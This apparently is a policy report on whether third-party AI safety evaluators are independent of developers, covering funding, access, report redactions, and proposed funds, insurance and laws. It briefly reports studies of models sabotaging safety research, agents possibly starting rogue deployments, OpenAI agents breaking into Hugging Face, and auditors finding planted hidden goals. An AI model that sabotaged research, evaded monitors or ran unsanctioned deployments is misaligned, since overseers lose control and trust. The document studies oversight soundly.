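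A small group of foundations, companies and governments funded the outside evaluators, and the funding was more concentrated than random allocation would have produced. Some concentration is unsurprising, since large foundations can support more evaluators than small ones. Sharing a funder doesn't necessarily make evaluators favour a developer, but if most of them rely on the same few funders, they may all neglect risks those funders consider unimportant.

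The study could map only disclosed ties and tests. If a developer commissions four outside tests and cites only one, the other three go uncounted and readers learn nothing about them. The count also gives a quick check the same weight as a month of testing, so the 68 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much of the safety evidence came from outsiders.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared what developers and third parties publish about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. A source scored 0 on a topic if it ignored it, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and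 third parties 2.64.

Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, and a paper about bias naturally explains how it measured bias. A developer's launch report, however, lost points for any of the seven topics it didn't cover. Scored the same way, an outside paper that earned the full 3 points on its single topic would have averaged only 3/7, or 0.43.

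Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study, and developers' reporting of environmental costs fell sharply after 2023. An interviewee from one developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders can't fill every gap. Only 8 per cent of launch reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject, presumably because they lacked the information.

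Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail was reported, not the quality of the tests, so a biased test with a full description would get a 3. They also left out joint evaluations with METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, because these covered other risks. Their scores are therefore no evidence that outside evaluators are more candid than developers about tests for dangerous skills.

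An evaluator that is independent of developers can still depend on someone else. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and asked who designed each one and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed. Only two reached a high degree of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti in South Africa used university hardware, cloud services and volunteers. Projects that controlled only their design reached partial independence at most. This result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

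They also examined the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. There is no record that Canada's institute ran one either, so national wealth can't fully explain the division of work. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scoring tools. The published records can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

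### Money and free credits

METR relies mainly on donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers (those that build the most advanced models) or at their direction. Its donors include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

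METR does accept free credits for using developers' models, and describes the amount as significant. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, likewise refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but takes credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AVERI charged nothing for an audit of Google DeepMind.

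These policies remove the kind of fee that gives rating agencies a reason to inflate ratings, but a developer can still reward leniency with access. With $71 million, METR could presumably pay to use public models if a company withdrew its credits, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model from a developer that didn't want it tested.

Refusing developers' money also makes hiring harder. METR's head, Barnes, says the organization has to compete directly with frontier developers for staff.

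Donors also pay for some tests governments use. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, gave $200,000 to Apart Research, which was testing for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office before the office's new enforcement powers took effect. A regulator that relies on such grants may find it easier to investigate risks that interest donors than other risks.

Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, has a different kind of interest, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. The direct incentive is probably small. An evaluator with $2 million of such shares, for example, would gain $2,000 if a favourable report raised their value by 0.1 per cent, but it could lose far more if a developer stopped cooperating.

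### What evaluators can see

Developers differ in how much access they give the same evaluator. In a study for UK AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had AI models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of them before its release. They could read the full chain of thought of the Claude models but not of GPT-5.

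Such differences can make the more open developer look worse. Suppose two models each consider sabotage in ten out of 100 tasks and attempt it in two. An evaluator who can read only one model's reasoning will find ten worrying cases for that model and two for the other. A reader who compares the totals will prefer the model whose developer revealed less. Evaluators can prevent this mistake by comparing the models only on the kinds of evidence they have for both, although that means leaving some of their findings out of the comparison.

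OpenAI later gave METR more access to a newer model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), a guide to setting up its coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. OpenAI could in principle see METR's tasks, because METR reached the model through OpenAI's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of testing companies' models protect evaluators' private information especially poorly.

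Testing a model also reveals little about the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessment as voluntary and mostly concerned with what models can do, rather than with a company's security and management. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the internal safeguards work. In 2026, however, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, a team from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that each exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

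The developer still decides whether such work takes place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce "meaningful test signals". This is a sensible aim, but it leaves the company to judge what is likely to be meaningful.

### Who controls the report

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the results. METR disclosed the same conditions in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Part of a communications team's job is to protect the company's image, as well as its secrets.

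METR staff member Sato has listed the cuts made to an earlier report, on GPT-5. They removed details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato says that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't verify this without the missing text, but the list includes no test scores or findings about risk.

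METR has worked on very different terms with other developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and had no company involvement. METR also ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies couldn't veto the report as a whole, but they kept other forms of control.

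| METR's evaluation | What METR could examine | The developer's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model before release, its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval |
| Four companies' internal AI agents, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and private information about their use and monitoring | Could remove its private information or withdraw silently, but not approve the whole report |
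| DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | Models already released | None |

In the pilot, METR asked whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. METR published this unflattering result under its own name.

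A company could leave the pilot at any time until it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. These terms allowed selective submission by a whole company. If five developers had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the public report would have covered the other four without disclosing that a fifth had taken part.

METR stands by its conclusions, but it also says that its need for good relations with companies affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

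Leaving poorly supported claims out of a report is normal good practice. But an evaluator may demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, which would bias the report even if every sentence in it were true. Leaving out comparisons between developers also makes the report less useful to customers who are choosing between them.

METR's confidentiality policy (METR, 2026) tells staff to base comments about developers on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements about a company's capabilities. The policy makes it safer for developers to share secrets, but if a company exaggerates in public, the outsiders who know this may be unable to correct it.

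Sometimes METR reviews a developer's own assessment instead of writing one. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) promised a new review if later changes to the public version of the report materially affected its opinions. It agreed overall that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it disputed some of the supporting claims and recommended closer study of whether the model could tell when someone was testing it.

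Another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, relied heavily on private evidence such as the company's internal tests. In its review, METR tried to mark the conclusions for which it had used private evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's description of that evidence, and that description is more reliable than Anthropic's only to the extent that METR is independent.

### Studies that never appear

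Some results stay private. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well two groups perform a task, such as writing software or planning work with a dangerous virus, when only one group has access to an AI model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. Of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

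Three out of 16 is probably an underestimate, because the researchers began looking for interviewees in published studies and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. They don't report whether the three unpublished results were good or bad news for a developer. Security is a legitimate reason to withhold details of how to make a weapon, so these cases aren't evidence that anyone hid a bad result. Missing studies can still skew what readers believe, as unpublished drug trials did.

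One interviewee said that researchers can protect their right to publish in a contract, but Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on bargaining power. A university group that needs a developer's unreleased model has little of it. Another interviewee said it was often impossible to tell from a developer's published model card whether participants had a day or a week for a task. A third noticed, while preparing a study, that the model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a developer updates a model partway through a study, researchers may end up comparing people who used different versions.

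### The dispute over independence

Some critics conclude that AI evaluators aren't independent at all, because they rely on developers for access and staff move between the two. Barnes and several senior people at UK AISI, for example, have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Critics worry that evaluators will share their former colleagues' assumptions.

Defenders of these evaluators reply that few people know how to test advanced models, and that most who do learned at the companies that build them. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. A former employee may also know where a company's tests are weak. These are good reasons to hire such people, but those who hope to return still have a conflict of interest. Readers can't tell from a list of former employers whether anyone softened a result.

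Critics also argue that a developer should have to prove its model is safe, whereas current practice leaves outsiders to prove it is dangerous. They add that tests achieve little if no law requires developers to act on bad results. These objections would apply even if every evaluator were neutral, so they have no bearing on whether results are biased.

Defenders answer that evaluators have helped prepare the way for regulation. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out. But a duty to test or report is weaker than a duty to hold back a dangerous model, and under the Illinois law the developer chooses its auditor. METR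 itself says its pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

Donations can create the opposite bias. METR warns that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and asks for donations to help provide early warnings. It may therefore feel pressure from donors to warn and pressure from developers to reassure. These pressures may partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

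### Governments have interests too

A government institute doesn't have to worry about fees, but the government it works for has its own aims. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety, so its employer is also its most important reader. A government may want to protect the public but also want AI companies to invest in the country, or need their models for its own work.

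Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, identify a more specific conflict of interest in testing models for secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to covertly favour a particular person or organisation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the security agencies that test models have good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer. But they all belong to the executive branch, so they have little incentive to look for a model that favours the president's administration.

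The executive branch also has influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. Other parts of the government control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues argue that a company could offer officials a biased model without being asked, in the hope of faster approval or a contract.

Their argument is about incentives, and they cite no case of CAISI overlooking such a bias. Their nearest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court ruled that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

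The conflict is also narrow. For instance, it gives CAISI no reason to understate how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Government and private evaluators may be able to check each other, because they have different reasons to overlook problems. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own evaluator to check models for secret loyalties to the executive branch.

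### Whether a tie has changed a finding

No one has shown that a developer's money changed what an outside evaluator concluded about an AI model's safety before release. Evidence from audits, ratings and drug trials suggests that it could, and the developer-funded evaluators in the mapping study had the opportunity to favor the developer. AI safety evaluations have no equivalent of the repeat readings that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

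There is better evidence that access matters. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the one team that could only send the model questions did not. That single failure could reflect the team's skill or luck, and a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Still, an evaluator with limited access could honestly report that it found nothing when one with more access would have found a problem.

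Barnes has said something similar about a real evaluation. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, she says that greater access and better methods let METR evaluate GPT-5 more meaningfully than earlier models, and that OpenAI deserves credit for sharing sensitive information. Her praise may well be justified, but it also shows the difficult position of an evaluator whose next project depends on the same company's generosity.

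The clearest documented case of a tie affecting a published safety report is METR's pilot. By METR's own account, its relations with the companies influenced which redactions it resisted and how it made other judgement calls. METR says its conclusions still hold, but no outsider has the material to check. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic and OpenAI, so dependence on access doesn't suppress all bad news, but readers can't tell from those criticisms how much was left out.

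METR's list of evaluations can't show whether ties to developers bias the results either. All its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models came from partnerships, while the three without company involvement covered other developers' models. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the models, the access or the relationship with the developer. In a fair comparison, two equally skilled teams would test the same version of a model with the same access, and only one team would depend on the developer for future work.

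One such comparison wouldn't be enough. If each team uses a different set of 50 tasks of similar difficulty and the model's true success rate is 40 per cent, the difference between the teams' scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points by chance alone. With ten models, the standard deviation of the average difference would be about 3 points, so a bias of less than about 6 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Using the same tasks for both teams would reduce the noise, but it would also hide any bias in the choice of tasks.

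## Rules meant to keep evaluators independent

Proposals for keeping evaluators independent differ mainly in which of the developer's powers they affect. Disclosure rules make those powers public without limiting them. Standard contracts limit what a developer can do to an evaluator it has hired, while pooled funds and compulsory insurance change who hires the evaluator.

### What readers need to know

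*Audit Cards* asks evaluators to describe themselves, their methods and their access alongside a result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra layer of reporting to help readers interpret evaluations. Such forms are useful only if they cover the right facts. Arena, FrontierMath and METR's pilot suggest six such facts, but an evaluator can address each in a way that sounds open and still tells readers very little.

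| Fact | Enough to judge the test | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | What the developer paid or gave in credits, and its share of the evaluator's income | "We received support from industry" |
| Task selection | Who chose the tasks, from what pool, what they left out, and whether they had already seen the model's answers | "100 tasks covering a range of hacking skills" |
| Number of runs | How many runs the evaluator planned and made, and how it combined them | "The model scored 62 per cent" |
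| Versions tested | Every version with its score, and which one the public got | "We tested an early version" |
| Developer's edits | What the developer had a right to change, what it changed, and whether this affects the conclusions | "The developer reviewed a draft" |
| Unpublished results | Every evaluation that began, and the reason for withholding any result | No mention |

The evaluator may not know about a developer's other evaluations, because the developer can commission them without telling it. Someone has to record evaluations before they start, as is done when drug trials are preregistered. The sponsors' advantage in drug trials shrank after preregistration was introduced.

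Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI. An IVO would file a plan before testing, justify any changes to it, and report the planned tests separately from later exploration. Every evaluation would also end with a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations, so that a developer couldn't hide a bad result.

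A conflict-of-interest statement is the easiest of these disclosures to write and probably the least useful. In the coin-jar experiments, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict, and readers can't tell from "the developer paid for this" how many points a score is off by. Disclosing the number of evaluations is much more helpful. A reader who knows that a score was the best of five, and roughly how much such scores vary, can estimate how much luck raised it.

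Even an evaluator that tries to be open may not be able to disclose all of a developer's edits. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their report explained its methods, its limits and the significance of the redactions. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the engagement. METR's report on four companies' internal agents also left out some context without marking each omission.

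An evaluator can disclose all six facts without publishing any test questions. But Brundage and colleagues argue that people can't judge how far to trust a developer from transparency alone, because many details about safety and security are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone with access has to check on the reader's behalf, so the terms on which that person works are very important.

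### Contracts, careers and draft reports

Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator who gets access to non-public information, and the public rarely sees the terms. If one evaluator insists on six weeks and the right to publish, while another accepts four days and lets the developer approve the report, the developer has a reason to hire the second. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

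A developer could still pick an auditor whose methods suit it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria instead of checking ones the developer has chosen. That stops the developer from dictating the test, but auditors' methods will then differ more, which gives the developer a wider choice. Standard terms therefore work best if someone other than the developer picks the auditor.

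The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its rule that nobody may evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. In 2026, the Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, these evaluators should keep full editorial control, declare any conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

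The rule on shares is easy to check, but an evaluator's next contract is often worth more than its staff's shares. The condition on commercial ties addresses this. To enforce it, someone would have to define "significant", because it is debatable whether an evaluator that earns 15 per cent of its revenue from one developer has a significant tie.

Editorial control over their own reports would be a large change for evaluators who now need a developer's approval. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that developers have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

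These categories can overlap. For example, a finding that a company's monitoring system misses half of all attacks is both unfavourable and security-sensitive. If the company removes the figure and the evaluator reports that the removal affects its conclusions, readers at least know that something important is missing.

*Embedded Assessments* also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause is better than the silent exit METR offered in its pilot, because readers would notice that a report was missing. The paper's final recommendations are stricter. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the developer could not block them.

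A fixed schedule also prevents a developer from inviting evaluators only when it expects good results. The paper recommends a continuous presence over occasional visits because companies' internal systems change quickly. But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may come to share their views. To counter this, colleagues based elsewhere could periodically review the evaluators' findings.

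Rotation and cooling-off periods are meant to limit the influence of relationships and career interests on evaluators. Under rotation, different people do each successive review. A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed. US law, for example, makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so people who leave a developer would also have to wait before auditing.

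A one-year wait weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose a tester plans to work for another five years and hopes for a job at a developer that would pay £100,000 a year more than the evaluator does. The wait reduces the extra pay from £500,000 to £400,000. A longer wait would weaken the incentive further, but it would make testers, who are already scarce, harder to hire. *Embedded Assessments* considers a blanket ban on people with past connections to developers impractical for the same reason, and puts more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts.

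Rotation alone has a disappointing record. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to rotate between factories but still filed false reports. An auditor who must leave one client still needs to win another, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotating individual staff within an evaluator may keep friendships from influencing the results, but the firm still needs business.

Those auditors also needed certificates, which they could lose for false reports. The value of an accreditation scheme therefore depends on how well it checks evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body could work. It would review some evaluations chosen at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints.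 An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and could lose its accreditation after repeated failures.

Random checks deter less when evaluators do few evaluations. Suppose the oversight body reviews one evaluation in five and an evaluator does four a year. If the evaluator slants all four, the body has a 59 per cent chance of reviewing at least one of them. If the evaluator slants only the one for its most valuable client, the chance is 20 per cent. It would make sense to review every evaluation of the most advanced models, since there are so few.

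Independence also can't compensate for missing information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much an audit could have discovered. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. An honest auditor working at the first level could therefore still pass a company that had lied to them.

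Governments' joint guidance has so far concentrated on measurement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers tests that use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgement, often using another language model. Repeatable methods make it easier for a second evaluator to expose a false score, but they don't stop a developer from hiring the evaluator whose test suits it best.

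### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. Their design works as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund. The fees depend on how much evaluation a company's products need and how complex it is.
2. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan. A committee, on which neither companies nor applicants vote, selects a qualified bidder by rotation or competition.
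3. The company can object if the IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a relevant qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The fund pays the IVO as it completes stages of the work, whatever it finds.
5. A reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto them.

The fund's administrator wouldn't see the findings, so the findings couldn't influence payments. IVOs would also be barred from selling advice to companies they evaluate. Without that rule, a company could reward a lenient IVO with a consulting contract even though someone else had assigned and paid for the evaluation.

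This resembles the package that cut false reports in Gujarat. Nobody knows how much each part of that package contributed, which is a reason to adopt all the parts together. But Gujarat assigned auditors at random, while a committee that looks for the most suitable IVO can develop favourites. The committee could limit its own discretion and keep some of the benefit of expertise by drawing lots among the qualified bidders.

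Under this design, an IVO wouldn't earn more for finding more failures, which removes a reason to exaggerate danger. Little is lost by not paying bounties, because they failed to sustain careful auditing in the model by Bova and colleagues. But paying for completed stages doesn't reward diligence either. The threat of having to redo poor work at its own expense would give an IVO a reason to look hard.

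Kalkar and colleagues also try to make it pointless for companies to withhold information. An IVO that lacked the evidence it needed could report that as its finding, instead of approving whatever it had been able to see. If a company refused access to its monitoring records, the IVO would say publicly that it couldn't assess the company's monitoring, and a sensible customer would treat this as bad news.

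The main objection to the design is that it needs a law and several institutions that don't exist. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into, with the initial money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling weakens the link between one company's money and one evaluator's report. But if four developers contributed equally and one left after a bad result, the fund would lose a quarter of its income.

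A trust can protect money that a company has already handed over. Meta funded its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the Board still needs Meta to top up the trust. An AI evaluator with similar funding would be free to criticise this year's model but might worry about funding for evaluating later ones.

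Compulsory fees deal with that problem. Public companies already pay for the PCAOB, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the US drug regulator's reviews of their trials. But the industry as a whole would still provide the income, and it could lobby for lower fees. A fund also can't do much about the close social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, many of whom have similar ideas about which risks matter. Assigning a different evaluator from the same circle may leave the same risks untested.

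### Competing private verifiers

Supporters of another approach expect competition to improve evaluations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises and criticises two versions. The law professor Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes a related idea called "private governance". *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that in his version, developers may choose whether to seek certification, and those that do are shielded from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

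The case for both is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules can't keep pace with the technology. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep their methods up to date. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that government would still set the outcomes that verifiers check for. Companies would opt in to gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

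AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Evidence from bond ratings supports this concern, since the older agencies' ratings rose and became less accurate as a new competitor grew. Competition improves what customers pay for, and the customers here are developers, who may value speed and leniency as well as technical skill.

Hadfield and Ball can reply that their proposals depend on licensing, which bond ratings lacked. An enforceable standard helps in theory, because even a biased evaluator will run a strict test if a lax one doesn't count. But it is hard to tell when a verifier has fallen below the standard. If each unsafe model it passes has a 2 per cent chance of causing an incident that exposes the mistake, a verifier that passes ten has an 82 per cent chance of keeping a clean record. The government would need to repeat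 some of the tests instead of waiting for incidents.

Giving certified developers legal protection makes leniency more tempting for verifiers. A developer will pay a great deal for a certificate that saves it £20 million in expected legal costs, even if no customer believes the certificate. A US discussion draft from June 2026 would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would have had little to fear from the people its mistake had harmed.

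Licensing is also only a partial safeguard. Fathom criticises an OpenAI proposal because developers would hire their own auditor instead of using a government-licensed corps with conflict-of-interest rules. A licence can exclude the worst evaluators, but a developer can still choose the most lenient one on the licensed list. Verifiers can compete and remain independent if a neutral committee assigns the work, as it would under the pooled fund.

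### Insurers as evaluators

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay for at least some of the harm a model caused, so it would risk its own money if it misjudged the risk. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £1 billion of insured harm, which makes the expected loss £10 million a year. An insurer that trusts a lenient evaluation, puts the chance at 0.5 per cent and charges £5 million will lose £5 million a year on average. An evaluator hired by the developer would not bear that loss and could get another contract after making the same mistake.

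Insurance in effect makes a reader of the evaluation pay for it, and the law keeps the market from collapsing by requiring every developer to take part. Insurers may also invest in safety measures that help many clients. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI underwriting company, compares this to fire prevention. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets no reward for also protecting the neighbours, while a company that insures the whole street gains from every fire it prevents.

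Insurers can also be biased. In the example above, there is a 90 per cent chance that no claim will arise in ten years. An insurer that charges half what it should will therefore probably look profitable for a decade, and will win customers from more careful rivals. Critics of regulation by insurance argue that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to gain market share, and have sometimes encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. If there are few competitors, insurers could instead overprice risks, since developers required to buy cover would have to pay.

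Insurers also care only about losses they have to cover. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing £10 billion of harm and a 2 per cent chance of causing £50 million. Society's expected losses are £10 million from the larger disaster and £1 million from the smaller one. If the policy pays at most £500 million, the insurer's expected losses are £0.5 million and £1 million, so it will worry more about the smaller disaster. Mandatory insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the catastrophes that most dangerous-capability tests focus on.

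Insurance wouldn't replace evaluators either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their clients use, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. Insurers can't price the risk without that information, and CSIS recommends licensing IVOs to provide it. If insurers hired the IVOs, lenient evaluations would cost the insurers money. If developers hired them and passed the certificates on, insurers would be in the same position as investors who relied on ratings paid for by issuers. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what their evaluators find, so the public might learn little more than whether a developer was insured.

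### What the laws and bills require

The existing laws and the main bill in Congress leave the choice of evaluator with the company under evaluation.

| Law, bill or code | Status | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 as a voluntary pilot | The company, from up to five IVOs approved by the state | The company |
| California's SB 813 | Listed as enacted September 2026; voluntary | A company that wants an evaluation | The company |
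| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Introduced July 2026 | The developer | The developer |
| EU code of practice under the AI Act | Applies to developers that sign it | The developer arranges the evaluation | By agreement |

In Connecticut, certification can support a company's defence in a civil case but doesn't fully shield it from liability. The reward for a lenient certificate is therefore smaller than under Ball's proposal, and a court can still hear evidence that the certificate was wrong. The state's consumer-protection department approves the IVOs and sets the standards for risk.

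Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers says the bill failed. In the version it describes, developers who met the standards of a body accredited by the attorney general would have gained protection from lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues, in a survey of legislation as of October 2026, list SB 813 as enacted in September, with the state's Government Operations Agency designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The difference in agency suggests that legislators rewrote the bill. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the law sets out how an organization qualifies as an IVO but doesn't require any company to use one.

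Illinois requires an audit by auditors who are competent and financially independent of frontier developers. But the developer hires the auditor, so the independence requirement has to counteract the auditor's interest in being hired again. The EU's code of practice asks developers that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in certain circumstances. The developer is responsible for arranging this, so it too can look for a sympathetic evaluator.

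The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to regulate the relationship between evaluators and developers. Members introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues' October survey still listed it as introduced.

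The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether the frameworks and their safeguards were adequate.

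For the yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the results. These rules prohibit direct bribes and shareholdings, but they still let the developer replace a strict auditor the following year.

The bill has stronger rules on edits to the audit report. A developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy. An official could then discover that a developer had removed a finding because it was embarrassing. IVOs would also have to report any material limit on their access.

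The standard IVOs apply is vaguer. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could disagree widely about the benefits of a model that speeds up medical research, and a developer would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing IVOs, which could reduce such disagreement.

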